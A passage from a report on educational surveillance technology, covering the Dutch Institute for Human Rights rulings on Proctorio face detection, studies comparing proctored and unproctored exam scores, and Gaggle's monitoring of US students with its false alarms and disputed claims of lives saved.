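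The Institute's chair, Jacobine Geel, called the interim ruling an important moment, and the press release described it as the first time anyone had made algorithmic discrimination plausible. The Institute had used similar reasoning in 2020, when it presumed discrimination by the dating app Tinder, whose pricing it could not inspect.

### The final ruling

VU responded with a statistical report by one of its own professors. In ruling 2023-111, published on October 17, 2023, the Institute accepted that Pocornie had not experienced more problems than other students and that her skin color had not caused the ones she had. In the two main incidents, Pocornie had taken longer than usual to get through the verification for one exam and had needed to restart during it. The Institute attributed this to other causes, "such as a poor internet connection or wearing glasses," as quoted in Times Higher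 Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023).

Proctorio has published some of the figures behind this account. It says VU's investigation found that Pocornie entered each of 15 exams within a minute, except for one two-minute delay. During that delay, she and a Proctorio support agent concluded over chat that her glasses were the problem, and she passed the check after adjusting or removing them. This is fairly good evidence about the cause of that one delay, because the chat was recorded at the time and the fix worked.

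The evidence for the other 14 logins is weaker. Proctorio infers that Pocornie passed each check in "two or less attempts" because there were no other chat transcripts. So the software could have missed her face on the first attempt every time without leaving a transcript. The company's account also covers only her entry to the exams, not the interruptions she reported during them.

The Institute limited its conclusion to Pocornie's case and said that Proctorio or similar software might still discriminate in other situations. It did not fault VU for failing to test the software for discrimination beforehand. According to Ad Valvas' *VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint*, the Institute understood that the university had relied on Proctorio's own information under the pressure of the pandemic.

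Pocornie did win on one point. The Institute found that VU's seven-month delay in dealing with her complaint amounted to racial discrimination. The Institute treats careful handling of a discrimination complaint as a duty under equal treatment law, so a university can breach that law through neglect, and the finding probably doesn't mean that staff ignored her because she was Black. Still, it contradicts what VU had told the minister about its great care. In *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), VU Amsterdam apologizes to Pocornie and promises to review both its complaint procedures and its use of remote testing.

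### Objections to the university's evidence

Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) argues that the professor's report did not prove the software was free of discrimination. The Dutch digital rights group had analyzed the report at the request of the Racism and Technology Center. It also objected that the Institute had looked at Pocornie in isolation instead of examining how the software works in general. Both organizations supported Pocornie and the professor worked for the university, so an independent statistician could have given the Institute a more reliable analysis than either side.

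The comparison of login times also doesn't account for Pocornie's lamp. "I had to take my exams with a light in my face," she said after the ruling, "while my white fellow students did not." If the lamp worked, her logins would take about as long as anyone else's, and the records would show no disadvantage. A fair comparison would have to include what each student did to pass the check, which a log of login times doesn't contain.

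Glasses and skin color may also have contributed to the failure together, since glare, like bad lighting, may cause more failures on darker faces. To rule this out, VU would have needed to compare Pocornie with lighter-skinned students who also wore glasses in similar light. Her success after adjusting her glasses shows that they contributed to the failure, but not that a White student with the same glasses would have failed too.

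In *Why we should believe Black women more than we believe tech companies*, the human rights lawyer Jansen Reventlow (2023) accuses the Institute of accepting "neutral" reasons for the failures over Pocornie's own experience. Preferring her account goes too far as a rule of evidence, because Pocornie could know that the software had missed her face but not why. Jansen Reventlow's objection to the Institute's leniency toward VU is stronger. The university had bought a kind of software with well-known problems and, in words she quotes, "mainly relied on the statements of Proctorio." The emergency may excuse that in spring 2020, but it is a weaker excuse for a whole academic year, especially after a student had complained.

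Shortly before the final ruling, the Dutch news service RTL Nieuws published its own test of Proctorio's face detection. PONT Data&Privacy's *RTL News* (2023) reports that RTL ran the test because Proctorio would not let it see the company's audit. RTL found that the software detected Black faces significantly less well than others, and three academics who reviewed the results agreed. Proctorio objected that none of the pictures came from a webcam, the same objection it made to Satheesan's test, but it had withheld the audit that might have answered the question.

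### A group disparity and an individual claim

Even a perfect test of the software might not have decided Pocornie's case. Suppose the webcam check fails 2 percent of the time for students with lighter skin and 6 percent of the time for students with darker skin. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats each login as independent. Over 15 exams, 77 percent of the darker-skinned students and 96 percent of the lighter-skinned students would have no more than one failure. Most darker-skinned students would therefore have a record that looks ordinary, although the software fails them three times as often.

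Explaining failures one at a time can also hide the disparity. If the darker-skinned students had failed at the lighter-skinned students' rate, four of every six of their failures would not have happened. Yet all six might involve glasses, a dim room or a bad camera. An investigator who examined each case separately could find an innocent cause every time and miss that those causes led to failure much more often for one group.

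Detecting the disparity takes far more data than any one student has. With these failure rates, a researcher would need about 375 independent logins from each group for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. A large university can collect that many in one exam period, but its logs don't include skin color. The Louisville team rated skin color from the photographs that the software had taken. A Dutch university would have to comply with European data protection law before using students' photographs this way.

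Pocornie had none of this data. VU had the login records, and Proctorio had the study it had commissioned. The interim ruling addressed this imbalance by requiring VU to produce evidence, but VU still chose what to submit and who would analyze it. Naomi Appelman, the lawyer who chairs the Racism and Technology Center, said the outcome "shows how difficult it is to legally prove that an algorithm discriminates."

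A claim that combines race and sex could be even harder to prove. Weerts and colleagues describe *Parris*, a case in which the EU's Court of Justice refused to recognize combined discrimination on two grounds when the claimant could not prove it on each ground separately. A court might therefore find no discrimination in software that worked badly only for Black women, if its average results for Black people and for women looked acceptable.

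Pocornie's case failed once the university disputed it, but six weeks earlier, in September 2023, the Institute had found discrimination in a case where the company itself raised the suspicion. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) analyzes that ruling. Breeze, a Dutch dating app, had told the Institute that its matching algorithm probably showed dark-skinned users less often than light-skinned ones. The Institute accepted this, found indirect discrimination and said Breeze had to correct it. Neither Breeze nor the Institute cited research to support the assumption.

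### What the Institute's rulings can achieve

The Institute's rulings are not binding, and it cannot impose fines or award damages. The rulings carry some weight, because the Dutch Supreme Court requires judges to give proper reasons for departing from them. The Institute also publishes the names of the organizations it rules on. In its most recent follow-up figures, about 74 percent of organizations took some measure after a finding of discrimination, though the Institute concedes that the effect is sometimes limited. A claimant who wants compensation can still go to a civil court afterward.

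The Institute prefers to keep the procedure informal, since binding rulings would lead more people to hire lawyers and act more formally at hearings. Informality makes it easier for a student to bring a complaint, but it doesn't help much with a question that needs a statistical study.

The Institute can investigate systematic discrimination on its own initiative, and it did so on a large scale after parents complained about the Dutch tax authority's handling of childcare benefits. It demanded the authority's records, analyzed them statistically and found that people of foreign origin had faced harsh enforcement more often. This finding created a presumption of discrimination in the individual cases that followed, so parents did not each have to prove the pattern.

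A similar investigation of proctoring could compare students across several universities. But the benefits inquiry took a year and a half, and the tax authority delayed it by treating cooperation as more or less voluntary. In its 2023 review, the Institute said it lacked the capacity to run such investigations regularly, although it expected the need for them to grow.

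## Experiments on exam scores, cheating, anxiety and learning

Even if the software's flags are often wrong, proctoring may deter cheating, as the Twente team suggested. Researchers have mostly tested this by comparing scores on proctored and unproctored exams. But scores measure cheating only indirectly, and they don't show how anxious students were or how much they will remember.

### Higher scores without a proctor

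Students usually score higher on tests without proctoring. *Interaction of Proctoring and Student Major on Online Test Performance* (Alessio, Malay and colleagues, 2018) studied 97 students in a three-week online course on medical terminology. Each student took four quizzes, two of them under Respondus Monitor and LockDown Browser, and couldn't be certain beforehand which two. Unproctored students scored 7 points higher out of 100 on the third quiz and 9 points higher on the fourth. These were the hardest quizzes, and scores on the first two did not differ significantly.

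The researchers randomly assigned whole sections of the course, not individual students, to different orders of proctored and unproctored quizzes. They excluded one of the seven sections from the analysis after a miscommunication about its quizzes. With so few sections, a difference between instructors could affect the result, although every student took both kinds of quiz. The software also locked the browser, so the lock may explain more of the gap than the camera does. An earlier study by the same team, without random assignment, found a gap of 17 points.

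Sarmiento Barbieri, Chiang and Vázquez (2024), in *Do Human Proctors and Anxiety Affect Exam Scores in Open-book Online Exams?*, randomized individual students in a large macroeconomics course in Illinois. Everyone took three midterms on a laptop, and chance decided which one each student took in a classroom with a human proctor. Students could use notes and textbooks but could not work together. Among the 567 who agreed to share their records, proctored scores averaged 7.8 points lower. The gap was about 5 points on the first exam, 8 on the second and 10 on the third. (The paper's text gives 16 for the second exam, but its table of mean scores shows about 8.)

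The same table shows that students in the sample missed 68 exams, 66 of them proctored, which the paper doesn't discuss. If the students who stayed away were those who expected to do badly under supervision, the real gap is larger than 7.8 points.

*Can we stay one step ahead of cheaters?* (2021), an earlier paper by the same three economists, reports two field experiments, one in a face-to-face class and one online. Proctored scores were 11 percent lower on average, and human proctors had a larger effect than a remote proctoring tool.

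Other studies have compared classes before and after a policy change. *Cheating in online courses* (Dendir and Maxwell, 2020) examined two online courses that introduced webcam recording for major exams and otherwise stayed the same. Average scores fell in both. *Impact of proctored examinations on students' performance* (Speth and Burr, 2025) compared two semesters of an online pharmacology course. *Exam Proctoring in Online Business Education* (Wuthisatian and Thanetsunthorn, 2025) did the same for the final exam of an online MBA economics course with 124 students.

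| Course | Type of proctoring | Who was compared | Unproctored advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical terminology | Recording and locked browser | Same students, order randomized by section | 7 and 9 points on two quizzes, no significant difference on two |
| Macroeconomics | Person in a classroom | Same students, individually randomized | 7.8 points |
| Pharmacology | Mostly a testing center, some Proctorio | Different semesters | 4.2 points |
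| MBA economics | Testing center or ProctorU | Different semesters | 12.6 points |

Comparisons between semesters are weaker evidence because different students took the exams. The pharmacology course also changed instructors, and only two of its six exams showed a significant difference. The MBA course kept the same instructor and exam questions, and its gap was still 12.3 points after the researchers accounted for grades, homework and other differences between students.

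*Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* (Scherrer, Petry and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 14 recent studies that compared proctored and unproctored performance, and nine of them also found lower scores under proctoring. It also describes an earlier meta-analysis of 49 studies, in which unproctored test-takers scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on average. The difference was larger on tasks whose answers were easy to find online.

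### Less cheating, more nerves or less time

A lower score under proctoring can mean that students cheated less. It can also mean that being watched made them nervous or that they hurried. The gap combines these effects:

gap = (*C*₀ − *C*₁) + *L*

Here *C*₀ is the average number of points students gain by cheating without a proctor, and *C*₁ is the average number they still gain by cheating with one. *L* is the average number of points students lose under proctoring for other reasons, such as nerves, distraction or haste. Random assignment can reliably estimate the whole gap but not its parts, so the 7.8-point gap in Illinois could be due almost entirely to cheating or almost entirely to nerves.

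*Academic dishonesty and monitoring in online exams* (Alguacil, Herranz-Zarzoso and colleagues, 2023) randomized webcam monitoring over Google Meet during a closed-book economics final. It compared the two groups' scores to measure the effect of cheating, which works only if *L* is zero.

The time students take is also inconclusive evidence of cheating. In the pharmacology course, students spent 35 minutes on an unproctored exam and 25 on a proctored one with the same time limit. They may have used the extra ten minutes to look up answers. But Chan and Ahn (2023), in *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning*, point out that students without a proctor may also take breaks or be interrupted by someone at home.

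Tests on which cheating is difficult or useless can help isolate *L*. Scherrer and colleagues randomly assigned 149 volunteers to take an intelligence test with or without webcam recording. The test included reasoning puzzles and a measure of processing speed, for which the researchers knew of no effective way to cheat. Recording had no significant overall effect on performance, which suggests that a camera alone doesn't make people do much worse. However, the volunteers received the same payment whatever they scored, so they had less reason to be nervous than students taking a final exam.

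A second approach is to compare two kinds of proctoring, since both limit cheating. *Effect of Remote Proctoring of the Orthopaedic In-training Examination on Scores* found no difference in 2020 scores between trainee surgeons who took the exam remotely and those who took it in person. The pharmacology students' scores didn't differ significantly either, and the Dutch medical students who took exams under Proctorio had similar results to those supervised by staff. Remote proctoring therefore seems no worse for scores than in-person proctoring. These comparisons can't show how much either kind lowers scores, because everyone was supervised.

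The MBA students are a partial exception. Those who used a testing center scored about 5 points higher than those who used ProctorU, and students new to remote proctoring scored 5.5 points lower than experienced ones. Both estimates are imprecise because only 65 students were proctored, and students picked their own method. Still, unfamiliar software could plausibly lower scores for reasons unrelated to cheating.

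### A gap that grew during the semester

The best evidence that cheating accounts for much of the gap comes from a programming course in fall 2019. Chen, Azad and colleagues, in *Learning to Cheat* (2020), analyzed 510 students who each took five proctored exams in a campus testing center and four unproctored ones wherever they liked. About 70 percent of the questions appeared on both kinds of exam, so the researchers could measure how much easier the same question became without a proctor. They modeled the expected score of student *i* on question *j* as:

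expected score = σ(*a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *γu*)

In this model, *a*ᵢ is the student's ability, *b*ⱼ reflects how easy the question is, and *u* is 1 for an unproctored exam and 0 for a proctored one. The logistic function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The coefficient *γ* measures the advantage of taking the exam unproctored, which averaged 3.3 percentage points.

The advantage grew from close to zero at the start of the semester to about 7 points by the end. Chen and colleagues concluded that more students were cheating and that they were getting better at it. Nerves are a less likely explanation for the increase, because students should have become more used to the testing center with each visit. But the pressure may also have risen, because the first proctored exam counted for 2 percent of the grade, the next three for 10 percent each and the final for 20 percent.

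The order of the exams makes the result more convincing. Each unproctored exam came in the week before a proctored one, so students had more practice by the time they reached the testing center, which should have reduced the advantage of taking an exam unproctored.

### Why unproctored scores can still rank students

Exam scores can be inflated and still show which students are strongest. Chan and Ahn tested this with data from spring 2020, when the pandemic forced a large Midwestern university to move its exams online halfway through the semester. They compared the in-person exam scores of 1,998 students in 18 courses with the same students' later scores on unproctored online exams. The correlation was positive in every course and averaged 0.59.

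In fully in-person semesters, the correlation between scores in the first and second halves was 0.74. Squaring these figures shows that early scores accounted for about 35 percent of the variation in later scores when the later exams were online, and about 55 percent when they were in person. In the nine courses with data for both kinds of semester, the gap between the correlations was smaller (0.63 against 0.74) and not statistically significant. Stress and improvised teaching in spring 2020 could also have weakened the correlation without any cheating.

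However, the correlation would not change if everyone gained ten points by cheating, because it measures whether students keep roughly the same relative positions, not whether their scores are accurate. In the study's supplementary material, online scores were about 0.4 standard deviations higher than in-person scores, and about 0.7 higher on multiple-choice exams. Some of this could reflect easier material or lenient grading during the lockdown. Score inflation matters less for a professor who grades on a curve than for a licensing body with a fixed passing score.

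Chan and Ahn also looked for signs that weak students had gained the most from cheating. If they had, online scores would have risen less steeply with in-person scores at the bottom of the class. They found no such pattern and concluded that cheating was either uncommon or ineffective. They acknowledge that their data are also consistent with practically everyone having cheated.

### Attempts to measure cheating itself

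Research led by Li Zhao of Hangzhou Normal University and Kang Lee of the University of Toronto found that students cheated more with a proctor present. In four field studies, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of Unproctored vs. Teacher-Proctored Exams in Reducing Students' Cheating*, randomly assigned students to an exam with or without a teacher supervising. More than 700 second-year students took part, according to King (2024) in *OISE co-led research challenges long-held assumptions about exam supervision and academic integrity*. The cheating rate was as low as 7.9 percent in unproctored exams, compared with 22.7 percent in proctored ones, and all four studies showed a similar pattern. Lee attributes this to students behaving better when they feel trusted.

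These proctors were teachers, so the finding doesn't directly apply to software or webcams. King writes that the researchers observed cheating directly instead of relying on students' reports, but he doesn't describe the method. A method that detects only some kinds of cheating could make one setting look more honest than it is. The studies were also "double-blind." Students can see whether a teacher is supervising them, so the term presumably means they didn't know what the researchers were comparing.

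An earlier field study found the opposite. In *Effects of Trust and Threat Messaging on Academic Cheating*, researchers assigned four university classes (296 students) to a proctored exam or one of three types of unproctored exam, to test the effect of telling students just before an unproctored exam that the university trusted them to act with integrity. Students without a proctor cheated significantly more. With only four classes, one unusually dishonest class could have distorted the result, so Zhao's randomized studies are stronger evidence. But Zhao's results are hard to reconcile with the many studies in which unproctored students score higher, and other universities would need to repeat the experiments before relying on trust alone.

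Evidence on remote proctoring is closer to what vendors would expect. *Practical randomly selected question exam design to address replicated and sequential questions* describes an experiment by Karim and colleagues with 582 randomly assigned participants. Remote proctoring reduced cheating but also raised concerns about anxiety and privacy. According to Wuthisatian and Thanetsunthorn, the comparison group followed an honor code, and participants took cognitive ability tests rather than course exams.

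Cheaper deterrents, such as reminders and warnings, may also reduce cheating. Zhao and colleagues found that a reminder about academic integrity before the exam reduced cheating with or without a proctor. In *Distance Exams*, Humbert and Lambin sent a warning to half of the students they had identified as cheaters in previous exams, and preliminary results showed that it discouraged further cheating. This method depends on identifying the right students, because a warning falsely accuses any honest student who receives it.

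Ariail, Khayati and Hulsey (2025), in *The Effect of An Integrity Statement on Exam Cheating by Accounting Students*, analyzed 8,465 exams. Some exams began by requiring students to acknowledge that cheating could lead to a failing grade or suspension. These exams had lower Proctorio suspicion scores, which the researchers treat as evidence of less cheating. They acknowledge that the scores can flag honest students and miss cheaters. At Twente, the scores barely distinguished the two groups. The warning may also make students sit more still, which could lower the scores of students who were never going to cheat.

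### Does proctoring make students anxious?

In *Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring*, Woldeab and Brothen (2021) surveyed 237 students in an online course that used Proctorio for all its exams. Most agreed with statements that proctored exams made them more anxious. Students who reported more of this anxiety had somewhat lower exam scores, with correlations between −0.15 and −0.24. The association with final exam scores was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for general test anxiety. Worry about being falsely flagged had almost no correlation with scores.

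The study had no unproctored group, and Woldeab and Brothen say it was not an experimental test of proctoring. None of their anxiety measures helped predict the final exam score in a regression that controlled for scores on three earlier exams. Students had also taken those exams under Proctorio, so if anxiety lowered those scores too, controlling for them would hide much of its effect on the final. The students who answered the survey were also doing better in the course than those who didn't, averaging 218 out of 255 points compared with 194.

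Proctorio draws a much firmer conclusion in its blog post *Proctoring Decisions Can't Be Made in a Vacuum*, which states that "online proctoring does not increase anxiety or lower scores." The post correctly quotes Woldeab and Brothen's finding about worry over false flags. It then concludes that anxiety doesn't reduce performance, although Woldeab and Brothen found lower scores among more anxious students and accepted that proctoring might cause anxiety.

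The post also cites Kolski and Weible, who reviewed 3,983 webcam-proctored exams and saw signs of stress in students with high test anxiety but not in those with low anxiety. Proctorio concludes that the webcam did not cause the stress. If every exam in the review had a webcam, as the post's description implies, the study can't show how stressed the same students would have been without one. The company's advice to offer a practice test is better supported, since the MBA students who were new to remote proctoring scored lower than the others.

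The Illinois economists tried most directly to connect anxiety to the score gap. Their students filled in a questionnaire on test anxiety. When a proctor was present, students with high anxiety lost about 11 points, those with moderate anxiety about 7, and those with low anxiety about 4. The difference between the high and low groups was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). Sarmiento Barbieri and colleagues concluded that anxiety explains part of the gap for some students.

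Cheating could also explain this pattern. Random assignment determined when each student had a proctor, but not who was anxious. A student who dreads exams may be more tempted to get help when nobody is watching, and would then lose more points when a proctor prevents it. Students with low grades also lost about 8 points more than those with high grades, and they too may have had more to gain from cheating. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to measure anxiety during both proctored and unproctored exams and include questions on which outside help is useless.

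Average effects can also hide serious harm to a few people, such as the disabled students who described struggling to concentrate because they feared being flagged. Results are hard to compare across studies because researchers have used different questions. Woldeab and Brothen (2026), in *Students' Experiences with Online Proctoring*, found no widely adopted and validated questionnaire on the subject and developed one with 12 items and separate scales for anxiety, fairness and perceived benefits.

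### The missing evidence on learning

None of these studies tested what students still knew months after the course. The closest evidence comes from the programming course, where Chen and colleagues observed that students studied less for unproctored exams as the semester went on, while their studying for proctored exams stayed constant. Proctoring may therefore encourage students to prepare. But each unproctored exam counted for only 2 percent of the grade, so students may have learned that studying for them made little difference to their grades. The study also doesn't show whether students who prepared less for the unproctored exams had learned less by the end.

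A better test would randomly assign students to proctored or unproctored exams for a whole course, then give everyone the same supervised exam several months later. The Illinois experiment came fairly close, because all its students took a proctored cumulative final. However, each student had taken exactly one proctored midterm, so the groups differed only in when they had a proctor.

Without such a test, a university whose exam scores fall after it introduces proctoring can't tell whether its students are learning more or less. Students who can no longer cheat might study harder. Others might spend part of the exam trying not to look suspicious, which would lower their scores without affecting what they know.

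### Unsupervised exams after ChatGPT

Chan and Ahn's data are from 2020, before ChatGPT was available (university press release, *Researchers find little evidence of cheating with online, unsupervised exams*, 2023). Part of their reasoning no longer holds. They argued that students who hadn't learned the material would gain little from a textbook or the internet because they wouldn't know how to use them, but a chatbot can answer the question even if the student doesn't understand it.

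*Unmonitored Online Exams* (Lannin, Flinn and colleagues, 2026) compared two sections of a personality psychology course that took identical in-person exams during the semester. In spring 2022, 153 students took a multiple-choice final in person. In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, 160 students took the final online without supervision. The online scores were significantly higher and correlated only weakly with the students' earlier exam scores, while the in-person scores correlated strongly with them. The format of the final predicted a student's score better than their earlier performance did.

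This makes it risky to assume that Chan and Ahn's finding still applies. It doesn't prove that AI caused the change, since the study had no unsupervised final from before ChatGPT and the 2023 students may have consulted search engines or one another. The score gaps in the 2023 and 2024 courses, about 4 to 13 points, also overlap with the earlier ones. But chatbots have improved greatly since those courses, so these figures may understate what a student could gain by cheating today.

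### Alternatives to watching students at home

Some courses have gone back to supervised rooms. *Stepping back from a digital age* describes a return to pen-and-paper coding exams in Texas A&M's first-year engineering program, which proctored online exams over Zoom during the pandemic. Chen and colleagues' programming course kept its exams on computers but held them in a testing center with a restricted network. Students could book a time within a three-day period, and each received a random selection of questions, so early test-takers had less to pass on. Caveon's secret shoppers and Zhao's 22.7 percent figure both suggest that cheating also happens in supervised rooms.

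Redesigning the questions costs less than supervising students but may no longer be enough. Sarmiento Barbieri and colleagues cite research in which students taking online exams scored higher on questions from publishers' test banks, which often circulate on the internet, than on newly written ones. *Online Academic Exams* (Vorsatz and Klijn, 2024) studied an unproctored final in which 463 students, divided into groups, received different versions of each problem and couldn't return to earlier problems. These measures make it harder to copy from a website or a friend, but a chatbot can answer a new question or a different version just as easily. The same problem affects Chan and Ahn's recommendation to test reasoning and application instead of memory.

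Oral exams let examiners ask students to explain their answers, but they take a lot of staff time. Giving each of the 1,159 students in the Illinois economics course one 20-minute oral exam would take about 386 hours. That time is easier to justify in a small seminar, or as a follow-up when a written answer raises doubts.

Speth and Burr suggest reserving proctoring for exams that certify what a student knows and leaving low-stakes practice tests unsupervised. This would reduce cost and surveillance. But each unproctored exam in the programming course was worth only 2 percent of the grade, and the score advantage still grew to 7 points. An instructor who wants students not to cheat on practice tests may have to give no credit for the score.

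## Gaggle in US schools: alerts, false alarms and student safety

School districts buy classroom monitoring mainly to find students who may hurt themselves or someone else. A school that misses a suicidal student may lose the chance to save a life, which is worse than an exam proctor missing a cheater. Gaggle, which monitors about six million students, can therefore justify more false alarms than a licensing body could for its exams. Districts rarely publish how many false alarms they get, so the best figures come from journalists' public records requests.

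### From a flagged word to a phone call

Gaggle's software scans students' email, documents, chats, calendars, the course website Canvas and, since December 2023, web activity. Gaggle's *Student Trust and Privacy Center* describes two rounds of human review. One employee reads each flagged item in context and discards mistakes, and a second decides how urgent the rest are. Gaggle phones the school about immediate threats and emails it about less urgent concerns. It asks the police for a welfare check only if three attempts to reach the school fail and a child's life seems to be in danger.

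Gaggle calls an item that it reports to a district an incident. Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) gives the totals for the 2024–25 school year:

| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Items scanned | 6.9 billion | – |
| Items reviewed by staff | 8.7 million | 0.13% |
| Incidents reported to districts | 482,203 | 5.5% |
| Emergency phone calls | 26,855 | 5.6% |

Gaggle's staff therefore discarded about 17 of every 18 items they reviewed. The company tells students that only about 0.0036 percent of cases led to an incident in 2020–21, but the percentage is tiny because the total includes every email and document. In 2024–25, there was about one incident for every 12 students, though some students probably had several.

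Gaggle also says it contacts the police in about 0.41 percent of incidents. At that rate, it would have contacted them nearly 2,000 times in 2024–25. That estimate doesn't include cases where a school received an alert and called the police itself.

Other vendors publish much less. In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025) compared the websites of 14 companies. Twelve offered round-the-clock monitoring, and four gave individual students a "wellness" or "risk" score. Only six advertised a human team that reviews the software's alerts. The study counted Gaggle among the companies without such a team, but Gaggle says it has one, so the real number is probably at least seven. Gaggle advertises a trained team based in the United States, but students suing the Lawrence, Kansas, school district allege that outside contractors do the work, according to a news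 report in the AI Incident Database.

### Lawrence: most alerts were nonissues

Many false alarms from Gaggle reached schools in Lawrence, despite two rounds of human review that should remove most of them. For the Associated Press, Lurye (2025) analyzed records of these alerts in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*. Gaggle reported more than 1,200 incidents to the district in ten months, and school officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework.

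One student, Natasha Torkzaban, said that Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health." Schoolwork should be one of the easier sources of false alarms to rule out. Gaggle (2023) has a category for "curriculum-related" searches that need no action, and an FAQ from Lawrence Public Schools told families that worrying words in research or stories would not need further investigation.

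A nonissue isn't necessarily a false positive, because an official might dismiss an alert if the student was joking or the school had already dealt with the problem. Not all of the other third were emergencies. Officials said Gaggle had detected "dozens" of imminent threats of suicide or violence, which would be a small part of the total. Combining Lawrence's figures with Gaggle's national ones suggests that school officials saw a real issue in only about one in 50 of the items the software picked out. This estimate is rough because Lawrence may not be typical.

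Gaggle can also delete the evidence a student needs to disprove a false alarm. In one case, it wrongly flagged a photography class's work as containing nudity and deleted the pictures from students' Google accounts before officials called the students to the principal's office. Those who had copies on their own devices could still show that the alert was wrong.

The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts. Smith reports in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that it has since replaced Gaggle with a competitor, ManagedMethods. According to O'Daffer and colleagues, ManagedMethods doesn't advertise a human review team. If that is right, Lawrence's own staff may now have to sort through everything the software detects.

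### Vancouver: a tenth of students and 3,500 exposed documents

Claire Bryan of The Seattle Times and Sharon Lurye of the Associated Press investigated Gaggle's use in Vancouver, Washington, for a group of newsrooms that includes The Hechinger Report. Between October 2023 and October 2024, Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students there, about 10 percent of the district's enrollment. At the Vancouver School of Arts and Academics, it issued alerts about roughly one in four students.

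The investigation doesn't explain why the arts school had so many. Its students may write more fiction and poetry, which often deal with death and violence. One student there, Bryn Foster, had to go to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene. Gaggle flagged more than 1,000 documents in the district for suicide and nearly 800 for threats of violence. The reporters found many serious cases among them and many false alarms, including an essay about the importance of consent, but did not say how many there were of each.

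The reporters could read the documents only because of a mistake. When they asked the district what kinds of content set off alerts, officials sent records containing links to Gaggle's screenshots, not realizing that anyone with the links could open them without a password. The links gave the reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, in which students wrote about depression, addiction, eating disorders and abuse. The district apologized.

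Gaggle had let the links open without a login so that a principal or counselor could respond quickly from a phone at night. It now requires a login after 72 hours, but anyone who gets a link before then can still read the document. After 30 days, Gaggle deletes material that raised no concern, but it keeps incident records until the student leaves, the contract ends or the district asks Gaggle to delete them. It doesn't mention deleting records of false alarms any sooner.

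### Arrest, suspension and involuntary examination

In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee was chatting with friends through her school account. They had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, though she isn't. When a friend asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle's software detected the message, and police arrested her that morning. Lurye reports that, according to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents couldn't speak to her until the next day. A court then put her under house arrest for eight weeks, ordered a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days.

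Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school hadn't used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the message as "a teachable moment." Gaggle didn't choose the punishment, but Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police. A company that alerts schools to violent language in a state with such a law can expect some alerts to lead to arrests.

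Dunn (2026), in *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron*, describes a case involving a message that was never sent. A boy in Marana, Arizona, was using a school laptop to write to his English teacher about a bad grade. He typed several jokes into the draft, including one about shooting up the school, which he read aloud to his mother and then deleted. The principal phoned her within an hour. She explained that it was a joke, but the school suspended him, and the family sued after its appeals failed. The district uses Gaggle, GoGuardian and Securly, and Dunn doesn't say which of them captured the draft. Gaggle's stated purpose doesn't bind the school. The company tells students that its product is not for punishing them, but Marana warns them that objectionable emails may lead to discipline.

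Officers in Polk County, Florida, told the school board that their safety program had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, leading to 72 involuntary hospitalizations under the Baker Act. This state law lets authorities require a mental health evaluation of someone who may be dangerous to themselves or others. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, said many children remember such an examination as traumatic and damaging. The figures don't show how many of the children hospitalized were in real danger, so it is unclear whether the examinations prevented harm or added to it.

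| District | Period | Gaggle alerts | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | Ten months | More than 1,200 | Officials judged almost two thirds to be nonissues |
| Vancouver, Washington | October 2023 to October 2024 | Alerts about nearly 2,200 students | No published count of false alarms |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | 2023–24 | Close to 1,000, including 281 for suicide | District doesn't measure effectiveness |
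| Polk County, Florida | Four years | Nearly 500 | 72 involuntary hospitalizations |

Polk has more than 100,000 students, several times as many as Vancouver, but received only about 125 alerts a year. Its safety program may have received only the most serious ones. If so, the share of all Gaggle alerts that led to an involuntary hospitalization was lower than the one in seven calculated from these figures.

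### Cases in which an alert led to help

Gaggle (2021) told US senators that one Friday evening it alerted Chris Taylor, the principal of Keene High School, to a student at risk of suicide. The district's computer system was down, so Taylor hurried to the school with the police chief and an assistant principal to find the girl's parents' phone number on paper. They reached her mother, who found her about to swallow a bottle of pills. Gaggle chose this example to defend its product, but if the account is accurate, the alert may well have saved the girl's life.

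A counselor in Vancouver told the reporters that families often don't know a child is struggling until the school calls. According to the former superintendent of the Highline district near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a victim of trafficking knew that staff could read what students typed and used Gaggle to ask for help. Students can only ask for help this way if they know about the monitoring.

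An alert's usefulness depends on what adults do next. The Owasso school district had used Gaggle since 2016 and received 168 harassment alerts in 2023–24. A nonbinary student at its high school died by suicide in 2024 after relentless bullying by classmates, and federal investigators later found that the district had shown "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment. One death can't show that monitoring fails in general, but the district didn't need software to detect the harassment that these families had reported directly.

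### The claim of lives saved

Gaggle says it helped save 1,088 students' lives in 2024–25 and 6,344 over five school years. Its website describes the 1,408 students it says it helped save in 2020–21 as "in the process of attempting or planning suicide." Most people who plan suicide don't die by it, and a parent or friend might have stepped in without an alert, so the number of deaths prevented must be much smaller. Among Gaggle's six million students, 1,088 deaths would be about 18 per 100,000 a year. That is well above the national suicide rate for school-age children, so the claim could be true only if Gaggle's students were at exceptionally high risk.

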